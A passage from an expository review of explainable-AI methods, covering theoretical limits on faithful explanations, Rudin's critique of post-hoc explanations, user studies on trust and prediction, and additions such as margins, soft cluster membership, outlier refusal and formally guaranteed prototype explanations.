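Mao and colleagues offer such a test. When an agent gives a wrong answer, the error may have occurred in writing, managing or reading its memory, and the output often doesn't show which. A diagnostic based on the features identified the faulty operation 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read a record of the agent's steps and 67.4% for a classifier trained on the agent's internal representations. The advantage over the language model is small, but it shows that an incomplete account can contain usable information.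 Mao and colleagues used the features only for diagnosis, because strengthening them did not reliably improve the agent's memory.

The defence works best for claims that a feature contributed to an output, since researchers can change the feature and see whether the output changes. It is much weaker for claims that a model ignored something. An auditor might find no feature for ethnicity in the graph of a loan decision, but if the graph has a replacement score of 0.61, 39% of the influence passes through error nodes that nobody can interpret. Ethnicity could have affected the decision through those nodes, or by changing the attention weights that the graph treats as fixed.

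## Whether a simple explanation can be fully faithful

Centroids, surrogates, rules and feature dictionaries are all wrong in some places about the models they explain. A better method might remove some of these errors, but whether any method could remove all of them is partly a mathematical question.

### Sorting inputs into groups

An explanation that can take only a few values sorts the inputs into groups, one for each value. Anyone who predicts the model's class from the explanation alone has to make the same guess for every input in a group. If the decision boundary runs through the group, that guess is wrong for the inputs on one side.

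Even a small number of groups can avoid straddling the boundary, and a model with two classes needs only two. At the last layer of the cat-and-dog network, where the boundary is flat, two centroids that mirror each other across it would reproduce every label, though k-means won't necessarily place them there. Earlier layers are harder because k-means cells have flat sides, and no finite number of them can exactly match a smoothly curved boundary.

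A finite set of explanations can only approximate the model's score. Suppose the cat probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and each of K explanations comes with one estimate of it. For every estimate to be within ε of the model's actual probability, K intervals of width 2ε must cover the whole range, so ε must be at least 1/(2K). With 15 explanations, the estimate is off by at least 3.3 percentage points for some input.

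Sorting inputs into two groups that match the classes perfectly only restates the prediction, like the label-repeating explanation discussed earlier. To learn more, a user has to know which inputs belong to each group, and describing their membership is as hard as describing the model. Description length is therefore a better measure of simplicity than the number of groups.

### The shortest program

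Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats the model *f* and the explanation *g* as functions from inputs to outputs and measures each by its *Kolmogorov complexity* K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language matters little, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length.

His main theorem is that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the language, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. This is because if g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g). The simplest error-free explanation is therefore exactly as complex as the model.

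K depends only on the function a network computes. If the cat-and-dog network had sorted images purely by the colour of the square, a few lines of code would have described it perfectly, however many parameters it has. To apply the theorem to a real network, we would need to know that no short program matches it, but there is no general method for computing K.

The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input. Suppose a model follows a one-line rule on all 32×32 colour images except 1,000 randomly chosen ones, where it does the opposite. Listing the exceptions takes about 25 million bits, so the model is complex and the rule alone can't match it everywhere. But the rule is wrong about only 1,000 of about 10^7398 possible images, nearly all of which look like random noise. In another model, the disagreements could fall on the borderline cases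 that people care about most, and the theorem can't be used to tell which situation applies.

Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero for any distribution of inputs. This is wrong, because the one-line rule has an average error of zero if the 1,000 exceptions never occur in practice.

### Approximate and local explanations

If some error is acceptable, the explanation can be shorter. Rao considers models whose score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, with *d* features that each run from 0 to 1. One can cut each axis into *m* equal intervals and store the score at the centre of every cell. No point is further than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cell, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). For L = 1 and an error of at most 0.1, this requires the following numbers of cells:

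| Features | Intervals per axis | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 |
| 10 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion |

These figures show how long an explanation may have to be in the worst case. A weighted sum of ten features can satisfy the same condition, but eleven numbers describe it exactly. Rao also states a lower limit on the error for every function of this kind, but a constant function is a counterexample because a one-line program reproduces it without error.

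A local explanation needs to be accurate only near one input, so it need not be more complex than a global one with the same worst-case error. Rao argues that it can be far simpler, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of *Lr/δ*, where *L* limits how fast the model's score changes, *r* is the radius of the neighbourhood and *δ* is the acceptable error. The proof works for small neighbourhoods. If *r* is at most *δ/L*, the score can't change by more than *δ*, so the score at the input is accurate enough for the whole neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the space into small regions with one constant each but omits the bits needed to store the constants from the explanation's length.

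Even where the proof works, it gives an explanation with little detail, such as "The score is about 0.7 around here," which mentions no features. The theorem also doesn't cover predicted classes, because they jump at the decision boundary. The equivalent statement for a class is that all inputs within the margin, meaning closer to the explained input than the decision boundary is, get the same prediction. This is short and exactly true, but it applies to only a very small region when the explained input is near the boundary.

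A short, accurate explanation may exist that no one can find. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that many explanation tasks are NP-hard or worse, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the task that the model performs. They prove that these four conditions can't all hold:

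- The task is complex.
- The model performs well.
- People can understand the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

Their theorem is an inequality that holds for any input *x* and output *y*:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to *y*, and ℓ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to *x*. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns *x* into *y*, and c is the same constant for all models. Averaging over the inputs and correct outputs of a real task gives the version about performance.

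The argument relies on data compression. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer calculate the probability of every output. With those probabilities, a standard code can store *y* in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, which is a small number if the model gave *y* a high probability. The explanation and the encoded *y* together specify how to produce *y* from *x*, so their total length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does the same. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

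For example, suppose the shortest program for the correct output is 10,000 bits long and the model gives that output a probability of 2^−2,000. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must then be almost 8,000 bits long, or about 1,140 characters at 7 bits each. A better model would give the output a higher probability, so its explanation would have to be longer.

Suzuki and Wang use length as a stand-in for interpretability, because nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. They calculate that a person reading day and night at a typical speed would read about 4 billion bits a year. The code and weights of a language model are a completely faithful explanation of it, but 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits each total 28 billion bits, which would take seven years to read.

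The inequality itself sets a much lower limit than those figures. C(y|x) can't be much larger than the length of the output, because a program can just print *y*. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the output takes about 10 bits, so the theorem puts practically no limit on how short an explanation can be. For a chatbot, it requires at most an explanation about as long as the answer, which is short enough for people to read. Suzuki and Wang note that a global explanation must be at least as long as any of these local ones, apart from a constant, but that is still a weak limit for describing how a model responds to every possible prompt.

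The limit could be severe for an image generator, since an uncompressed 512×512 colour picture takes 6.3 million bits. It could also be severe for an explanation that covers the model's internal values, which the theorem allows if those values count as output. The shortest faithful explanation of a chatbot may well be far longer than the limit, but the inequality doesn't prove it.

A "complex" task in this sense may also be just noise. If the task is to predict 1,000 coin tosses, C(y|x) is about 1,000 bits for nearly every sequence. The best model gives each sequence a probability of 2^−1,000, and "all sequences are equally likely" explains that model completely in one line. This is consistent with the theorem because performance here means the probability given to the correct output, which is tiny even though no model could do better. At the other extreme, if the correct output is a copy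 of the input, the other three conditions are easy to meet. Suzuki and Wang see little hope of calculating where a practical task lies between these extremes.

A completely faithful explanation must let a computer recover every output probability to any desired precision, so an explanation that is off by one in a million fails. Suzuki and Wang leave nearly faithful explanations to future work. They advise explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. Rao similarly concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error all at once. His theorem about simpler explanations supports this only if a single disagreement between the explanation and the model counts as more than negligible error.

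### Explanations that rule out other models

An explanation can be true and still teach the user nothing. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, test for this by asking how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be:

1. Start with the set of all models that one considers possible, such as all decision trees with up to three questions on each path.
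2. After seeing the prediction for an input *x*, keep only the models that make the same prediction for *x*.
3. After seeing the explanation, keep only the models for which that explanation would also be valid.

The explanation is *informative* if the last step leaves a less complex set of models. The measure of complexity is the set's *Rademacher complexity*, which reflects how well its members can fit random labels:

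R = average of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) over all models *g* in the set

The inputs x₁ to xₙ are random, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. If the set contains a model to fit almost any sequence of tosses, its members could be doing almost anything, and R is high.

For example, suppose the model is known to be a weighted sum of the features. Its gradient consists of the weights, so the gradient and one prediction leave only one possible model, and R falls to zero. Now suppose the model may also have tiny, steep ripples on top of the weighted sum. The gradient at *x* may then reflect only a ripple, so the explanation is no longer informative.

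The proof for differentiable functions in general uses the same idea. One can bend any function that fits the random labels at the *n* inputs in a tiny area around *x*, so that it has the required gradient at *x* but keeps its value at every input. The models consistent with the explanation therefore fit random labels as well as the full set of models did.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other popular methods, for models with scores between −1 and 1. (Some of the results in the last column require *n* to be large enough.)

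| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with a limited and slowly changing gradient |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchors rule with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Some input with a different prediction | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

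The SHAP result is less obvious than the gradient result, because SHAP depends on the model's behaviour far from *x*. But SHAP's contributions for *x* depend only on the model's average score and its scores for inputs that share at least one feature value with *x*. A deep enough tree can match that average and those scores while fitting any random labels on inputs that share no feature value with *x*.

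A rule with 95% precision fails for a similar reason. A deep tree can make small exceptions to the rule wherever fitting the random labels requires them, and the rule's precision can still be exactly 95%. A k-means group in which 95% of the inputs get the same prediction seems to have the same weakness.

The work's title is broader than its theorems, since two kinds of explanation are informative even when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. One is a rule with 100% precision that covers a meaningful share of inputs. The other is the exact nearest counterfactual, which guarantees that every closer input gets the same prediction as the original input. Both hold without exception across a whole region of inputs. In practice, a search may miss the nearest counterfactual.

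Whether an explanation is informative also depends on what the user already knows. If a developer can show that a model's gradients change slowly, gradient explanations become informative. Such models can still be useful, and Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature as examples. But their definition of "informative" only separates some information from none, so an explanation that meets it may still reveal very little.

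An uninformative explanation can be useful too. If a bank truthfully tells an applicant that €10,000 more income would have led to approval, the applicant learns something valuable, even if it hardly narrows down what the model does with other people. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that explanation methods also examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, and that nobody can judge such a method formally by treating each explanation in isolation. That standard is reasonable for an auditor looking for general patterns, but less so for the applicant. Günther and colleagues have auditors and regulators in mind when they conclude that current local explanations are hard to reconcile with the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

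### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argued in 2018, without using any of these theorems, that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it were completely faithful, she argues, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. A judge who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them or, in her view, the black box itself. She wants people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because they don't need a separate explanation.

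Rudin adds that a surrogate can closely match a model's predictions for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that does not use it. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

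*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the standard depend on the stakes. Machine learning developed mainly for tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where mistakes do little harm. In high-stakes decisions, a single error may be too many. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which defends post-hoc explanations, reports that some critics go further and call them "fool's gold" that gives only "ersatz" understanding.

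The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations meant to replace the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "No change smaller than 0.35 would flip this prediction," can be entirely true even though it leaves most of the model undescribed.

The argument about the unreliable tenth is stronger, but it depends on people not knowing where the errors are. If they knew that all the errors fell on inputs with small margins, they could rely on the explanations for other inputs. An average of 90% doesn't show where the errors are, so Rudin is right about explanations that come with only an average.

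Her last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, doesn't follow. A model can be accurate even if the explanation of it is poor, and tests on new data can measure its accuracy directly. Conversely, *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) notes that an explanation may be highly faithful to a model that performs badly. It would be safer to conclude that an unreliable explanation adds no reason to trust a model beyond its test results.

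Oh defends approximate explanations by arguing that science has always relied on simplifications. He thinks a post-hoc explanation can lead to real understanding if its users acknowledge that it is approximate and test what it suggests. This argument is persuasive for researchers, who can check a hypothesis by experiment, but it doesn't help a defendant who has to respond to a risk score and can't run experiments. Oh limits his case to scientific models that researchers can access, and leaves out proprietary systems such as COMPAS.

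Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, narrow the defence further by arguing that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model that predicts well doesn't show how the world works. The cat-and-dog network predicted well as long as the coloured squares followed the training rule, and "red squares mean cat" is a faithful account of what it learned, but it doesn't explain what makes an animal a cat. Oh and Jin keep part of the earlier position, since scientists also learn from idealised models they know to be false. They accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world, but support for that hypothesis has to come from established theory, comparable systems or new experiments.

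### Accuracy and fidelity are different trade-offs

Oh and Jin describe an explanation as an approximation of the model, which is itself an approximation of the world. Accuracy is how well the model matches the world, and fidelity is how well the explanation matches the model. Simplifying the model might reduce accuracy, while simplifying the explanation of a fixed model might reduce fidelity, though people often speak of the two losses as one.

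Rudin disputes that using a simpler model means losing accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, and the most accurate models her team found were simple. Different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on the same data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

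Rudin's comparison of COMPAS with three simple rules, which used data from Broward County, Florida, shows only that a public model can match a secret one. She notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would apparently be readable if the company published it, so the comparison doesn't test a simple model against a complex one. She also cites studies that do, and these are better evidence. In them, readable models and standard machine-learning methods predicted many kinds of reoffending about equally well.

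Rudin denies only that a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is inevitable. Her own approach to building rule-based models puts a price on simplicity by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. She also accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, although she has never come across such a task.

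On fidelity, Rudin and the theorists largely agree, because her claim that explanations must be wrong is about a fixed, complex model. A readable model can be as accurate as a complex one and still be a poor explanation of it. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on a task with two classes:

| Model | Right about the world | Agrees with the complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model | 90% | 100% |
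| Readable model with the same errors | 90% | 100% |
| Readable model with errors on other cases | 90% | 80% |

Even if three rules predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does, they may not explain why COMPAS gave a particular person a high score.

An agency that is still choosing a model can avoid the loss of fidelity by choosing a readable one. Rudin suggests two policies to encourage this. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. Neither would help an auditor reconstruct decisions that a complex model has already made.

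For some tasks, a large model may have no readable alternative. Suzuki and Wang point out that computers didn't write text well until large language models arrived, and they suspect that no short program ever will. If they are right, users of these models will have to rely on incomplete explanations.

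## What users conclude and what can be added to correct it

An explanation that misplaces a model's decision boundary does harm only if people believe it and act on it. Several experiments have tested what people do with explanations, but only one of those described below used explanations built from clusters.

### Similar images and trust

Liu and Arık tried their clustering method on photographs of magnetic tiles, which their network classified as defective or sound with 94% accuracy. In each trial, a user saw a tile, the network's prediction and three training images without labels, then rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 5. Sixteen users took part in 419 trials.

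| Where the three images came from | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| All training images | 2.59 |
| Images with the same type of defect as the tile | 2.95 |
| Images with the predicted label | 3.01 |
| The ten most similar images | 3.67 |
| The ten most similar images with the predicted label | 3.91 |

Each mean has a margin of error of about 0.25, so similar images clearly raised trust. The study doesn't show whether users trusted the right predictions, because the published scores don't separate trials with wrong predictions from the rest. If the researchers picked tiles at random, there were only about 25 such trials, or five for each row of the table.

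Liu and Arık think a method of this kind should be judged by whether people become more inclined to accept the model's prediction, correct or not, which is a measure of plausibility. In a second study, 18 users picked which of 12 images was most similar to a test image. They picked one from the clustering method in 41% of trials (25% would be chance). Liu and Arık count it as a strength that the method finds very similar images even when the network is wrong, but a user would then see convincing support for a mistake. Keeping only images with the predicted label makes this worse, because it removes similar images with other labels that might have warned the user.

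### Predicting what the model will do

A stricter test is whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 such predictions from 32 undergraduates for two models, one classifying film reviews and the other earnings records. They chose inputs so that nobody could do well by just guessing the correct label.

In half of the tests, users studied examples and then predicted the output for new inputs. In the other half, they saw an input with its prediction and guessed the model's output for an altered version. About half of the alterations flipped the prediction, so this test measures how well people know where the decision boundary lies near an input. Without explanations, users were right 63% of the time.

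The table shows how many percentage points users gained once they had explanations. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last combines both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Earnings records | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | +9.5 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | +2.5 |
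| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on earnings records and the prototypes' gain on altered inputs were statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons of this kind, so they could expect about one significant result even if no explanation helped. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study can't rule out useful gains from the other methods.

An explanation can fail to cover the case a user needs to predict. In one example, a review called a film "bittersweet", and Anchors gave that one word as its rule for the model's positive prediction. When the review was altered to say "teary" instead, the model's prediction flipped, but the rule no longer applied, so it gave users no basis for predicting the change.

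Users also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to measuring faithfulness by asking people.

Explanations don't always raise users' trust or help them predict a model's output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites a study in which maps of influential pixels had no effect on people's trust in a model that guesses ages. It also cites one in which visual explanations didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about images.

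### The right predictions from the wrong features

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to mislead people. They built a model that uses race and gender to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or reoffend, then wrote three explanations of it as if-then rules. They showed each of 41 law students either one of these explanations or the model's own rules, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

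| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9% |
| Rules with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The second and fourth rows differ in fidelity by less than one percentage point, but the share of students who trusted the model was almost nine times as large in the fourth. With only about ten students per row, the percentages are rough, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The students trusted the model despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

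The trick works because other features can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead, using an example with two features that are always equal in the data. The model predicts class 1 when the second feature is positive, while the explanation predicts class 1 when the first is. They agree on every input that occurs, but their decision boundaries are at right angles. Anyone who used the explanation to predict the effect of changing only one feature would get the wrong answer.

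### Accepting wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for experiments on how a model's advice affects people's accuracy. They point out that earlier studies used models that were far more accurate than the people they advised. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51% right, the model got 87%, and people with the model's help got 75%. An explanation that simply made people follow the model's advice would have looked helpful in that study.

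The researchers chose tasks on which people and models were about equally accurate. For beer reviews, people alone judged 82% correctly and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words LIME highlighted reached 88%. The highlights improved people's accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

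The same happened with questions from a law school admission test, where a person had written the explanations. Those explanations argued well for an answer rather than approximating the model, so a more faithful account of the model would not necessarily stop people from accepting bad advice.

Book reviews were an exception. Highlighting the words that supported the prediction raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

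None of these studies sorted inputs by their distance from the decision boundary. Bansal and colleagues come closest, because they compared people's agreement with the model above and below a confidence threshold. For a network that ends in a two-class linear readout, the confidence before any correction is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−‖w‖ × margin))

so it puts inputs in the same order as the margin at the last layer. But the threshold for beer reviews was 89%, and a prediction made with 85% confidence is hardly borderline. The researchers had also removed ambiguous reviews so that every question had a clear answer.

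These experiments all date from 2021 or earlier and used models that are small by current standards. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers newer models, but uses another model in place of the human reader. This evidence is enough to conclude that explanations can mislead people, but not that cluster explanations mislead them most near the decision boundary.

### Confidence and distance to the centroid

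An explainer can restore some of the information that a centroid discards. The five inputs from the earlier worked example show which errors each addition would reveal. Inputs A, B, C and D all get the explanation "P", and E gets "Q". The last column uses a simple formula for partial membership, discussed below.

| Input | Prediction | Confidence | Distance to own centroid | Membership of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
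| A | class 0 | 62% | 0.5 | 91% |
| B | class 0 | 98% | 3.0 | 83% |
| C | class 1 | 60% | 0.58 | 91% |
| D | class 1 | 71% | 1.9 | 54% |
| E | class 1 | 75% | 1.9 | 46% |

Reporting the margin or the confidence would distinguish A from B, whose shared explanation hid that A is close to the boundary. This requires only one extra number, which the network has practically computed already. A raw margin of 0.16 would mean little to most users, but they could understand "closer to the boundary than 95% of inputs". Confidence is more familiar, but it can be very inaccurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's confidence scores using held-out data before showing them.

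Showing users the model's confidence looks promising, since in this experiment confidence alone did about as well as confidence with an explanation on all three tasks. But no group saw the model's advice without its confidence, so we can't tell how much the confidence helped.

Reporting the distance to the centroid also takes almost no extra computation, because the explainer already calculates it when assigning the cluster. Like an error node in an attribution graph, it shows how much the simplified account leaves out. On its own it is a poor warning, because B is the furthest of the five inputs from its centroid but has the most secure prediction. It is more useful alongside a margin from the same layer, because the explainer can then warn users whenever the distance is at least as long as the margin, as it is for all five inputs.

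### Soft membership

Partial membership gives an input a share in every cluster. The shares in the table come from weighting each centroid by 1/(1 + distance²) and scaling the weights to add up to 100%. D and E get almost the same explanation, 54% and 46% membership of P, which removes the false difference between them. A and C still get 91% each, although they are on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Membership depends only on the centroids, so it can smooth the borders between cells but can't show where the prediction changes.

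Liu and Arık use a steeper formula, (1 + distance²/100)^(−50.5). Applied to the same distances, it gives D a 60% share in P and gives A more than 99%. Their fidelity scores all come from soft assignments, so they don't show how much softness adds to fidelity. Soft assignments also make long paths considerably more complicated. With five clusters at each of four layers, a path of four cluster numbers becomes a table of 20 percentages.

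### Reporting who disagrees

An explainer could also state how often the model's predictions agree within a cell, as in "the network classifies 90% of these images as blond". This is the single-input version of consistency, and it would alert a user to errors like that of C, which gets the same explanation as P but a different prediction. The calculation takes little extra computation because the network has already processed the training images, but it has to use the network's predictions rather than the true labels.

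Such a figure can be badly misleading for small cells. Suppose a path contains five randomly drawn images and the network gives them all the same label. The true rate of disagreement could still be 45%, because at that rate five images would all agree about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The same calculation gives a limit of 31% for eight images and 3% for 100. The ImageNet paths averaged about five images, so many would need a warning along with their percentage.

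Showing the disagreeing images is more informative than giving a percentage. The nearest one, C, also limits A's margin. C is 0.3 away from A, and any route between them must cross the decision boundary, so A's margin can't be more than 0.3. Liu and Arık's last condition instead dropped similar images whose label differed from the prediction.

In a comparable test with text, Bansal and colleagues included a version of their explanations that highlighted words for both classes instead of only the predicted one. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to follow the model when it was wrong. In the main study, it had no significant effect on overall accuracy, and fewer participants found it useful, so people may well prefer explanations that leave out the counter-evidence.

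### A nearest counterfactual

A counterfactual gives the user a point just across the boundary. For A, this would be a representation only 0.16 away, a concrete example of how close A is to the boundary. Finding such a point requires a search, and at a hidden layer the result is a list of numbers that someone still has to turn into an image or a sentence.

Hase and Bansal tested this addition together with a kind of margin, the gap between the model's two class scores. Their method samples altered versions of the input and picks one that flips the prediction with as few edits as possible. It then shows the edits one at a time, with the score gap after each. When users had to predict the model's output for an altered input, the method changed their accuracy by 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so it may have helped a good deal or done harm.

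The "bittersweet" review suggests that the benefit might be small because one point on the boundary does little to show which side a different input falls on. The counterfactual replaced "bittersweet" with "sappy" and changed two other words. Users then had to judge whether the version with "teary" differed from the original in the same relevant way.

### Refusing to explain

K-means assigns every input to some cell, however odd the input is. Kroeger and Bindschaedler's outlier detector can decline to do so:

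1. It summarises the representation at each layer with six statistics: the largest, smallest and mean value, the variance, the skewness and the length.
2. It fits a set of bell-shaped clusters to these summaries and sets a likelihood floor for each cluster, for example at the level that 99% of its training images exceed.
3. If a new input falls below the floor, the detector writes −1 in place of the cluster number at that layer.
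4. If the finished path is rarer among the training images than a chosen threshold, the detector flags the input as an outlier.

They trained networks on faces, house numbers and small photographs, and tested the detector on random noise and on images from other collections. At a setting that accepts 95% of ordinary images, it wrongly accepted 6–7% of these outliers on average. A detector that relies on the network's confidence wrongly accepted 21–72%, so a high confidence score is no reason to trust an explanation of an unfamiliar input.

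The detector's scores may slightly overstate its performance. The researchers chose the number of clusters using a large set of random images, and that set also seems to supply one of the seven kinds of outlier in the test. The scores also don't directly apply to explanations built with k-means. Shuffling the numbers in a representation leaves all six statistics unchanged, so the detector can't distinguish two images that activate entirely different units with the same set of values.

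Refusing to explain some inputs addresses a different problem from the one the margin addresses. A house number shown to a face classifier should get no explanation, but A would get the same explanation as before because it is close to its centroid. A rule based on distance would be more likely to refuse B, whose prediction is the most secure. Refusal also leaves some ordinary users without an explanation. A floor that rejects 1% of ordinary inputs at each of four layers could reject up to 4% of them in total. If the ImageNet transformer's explainer refused every path outside the 1,000 most common, 53% of images would get no explanation.

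### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

In 2026, Soria, Chihani and colleagues, in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, proposed explanations that leave no room for a different prediction. They study networks that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes and add up the weighted similarities to get a score for each class. Such a network normally explains itself by showing its strongest matches. Their example uses two kinds of penguin (the names of the prototypes are only there to help the reader):

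| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image 1 scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. Image 2 scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so it predicts an emperor. Both images have the same strongest match, "royal beak, 8", even though the predictions differ. This is the same failure as when a centroid represents inputs on both sides of the boundary.

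One proposed remedy adds the next strongest match to the explanation until no other prediction is possible. Given only "royal beak, 8", a user knows that the other similarities are between 0 and 8. In the worst case for the royal penguin, emperor would win by 216 to 120. Adding "neck patch, 3" limits the remaining three similarities to 3 or less. Royal then wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so the two matches guarantee the prediction, and Image 2 no longer fits the explanation. Consistency and sufficiency, as Dasgupta and colleagues define them, are both 1 by construction.

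On real images, the guarantee takes far more than two matches. These are the average numbers of prototypes required:

| Images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 62 |
| Cars | 12 | 141 |
| Pets | 68 | 123 |
| Birds | 217 | 352 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading. The averages don't quite prove that, since many predictions could need fewer than ten prototypes even if the average is 12. But they do show that a short list often doesn't determine the prediction. A long explanation is also a useful warning that the prediction may be wrong, because wrong predictions needed longer explanations on all four datasets in the table.

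A second approach lists distances between parts of the image and individual prototypes, and uses the triangle inequality to bound the distances it leaves out. Its explanations were more compact on CIFAR-10, with fewer than nine distances on average. For the bird photographs, it needed 671 distances for correct predictions and all 98,000 possible pairs for wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that people can't read explanations with thousands of entries.

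A cluster explanation could include a modest guarantee of the same kind. With a linear readout, every input whose distance from a centroid is less than the centroid's margin gets the centroid's prediction. P's margin is 0.32, so "within 0.32 of P" would guarantee class 0, but none of the five inputs is that close. At earlier layers, finding the centroid's exact margin is much harder. Guarantees of either kind also start from the representation, so they don't explain how the network computed it from the pixels.

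### Attribution for distance-based classifiers

Some explanations compare distances, such as "this image is closer to these examples than to those". Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, show how to attribute decisions based on such comparisons to the input's features. They cover nearest-neighbour models, which take a vote among the closest training examples, and support vector machines, which weight the input's similarity to selected training examples.

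Their method starts by comparing examples from opposite classes in pairs. For an input *x*, a positive example *u* and a negative example *v*,

‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖² = 2(u − v)·(x − m)

where *m* is the midpoint between the two examples. The right-hand side is a weighted sum, so each feature has its own share in it. With a single nearest neighbour, the closest positive and closest negative example settle the prediction. For larger votes and for support vector machines, the method combines many such pairs in a small network whose decision boundary is exactly that of the original classifier.

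Computing the attributions takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice. Bley and colleagues tested the attributions by removing features in the order of importance they gave and recording how soon the prediction flipped. Their method beat two alternatives, including SHAP, on nine of 11 datasets for nearest-neighbour models, and came first or second on eight of 11 for support vector machines. They gave SHAP only ten random feature-removal orders to limit computation, so more computing time might have narrowed the gap.

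The exactness applies to the classifier's boundary, but the step that distributes the score among features uses approximations and adjustable settings. Bley and colleagues mention earlier work that did the same for k-means, but there the attribution explains why an input belongs to a cell, which may have little to do with the model's prediction. Applied to C and the centroids P and Q, the formula gives 2(P − Q) = (−8, 0), so all the credit goes to the first number in C's representation. The model gives the second number three times as much weight as the first, so even a perfect account of the cell boundary would point the user to the wrong feature.

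### The price of a longer explanation

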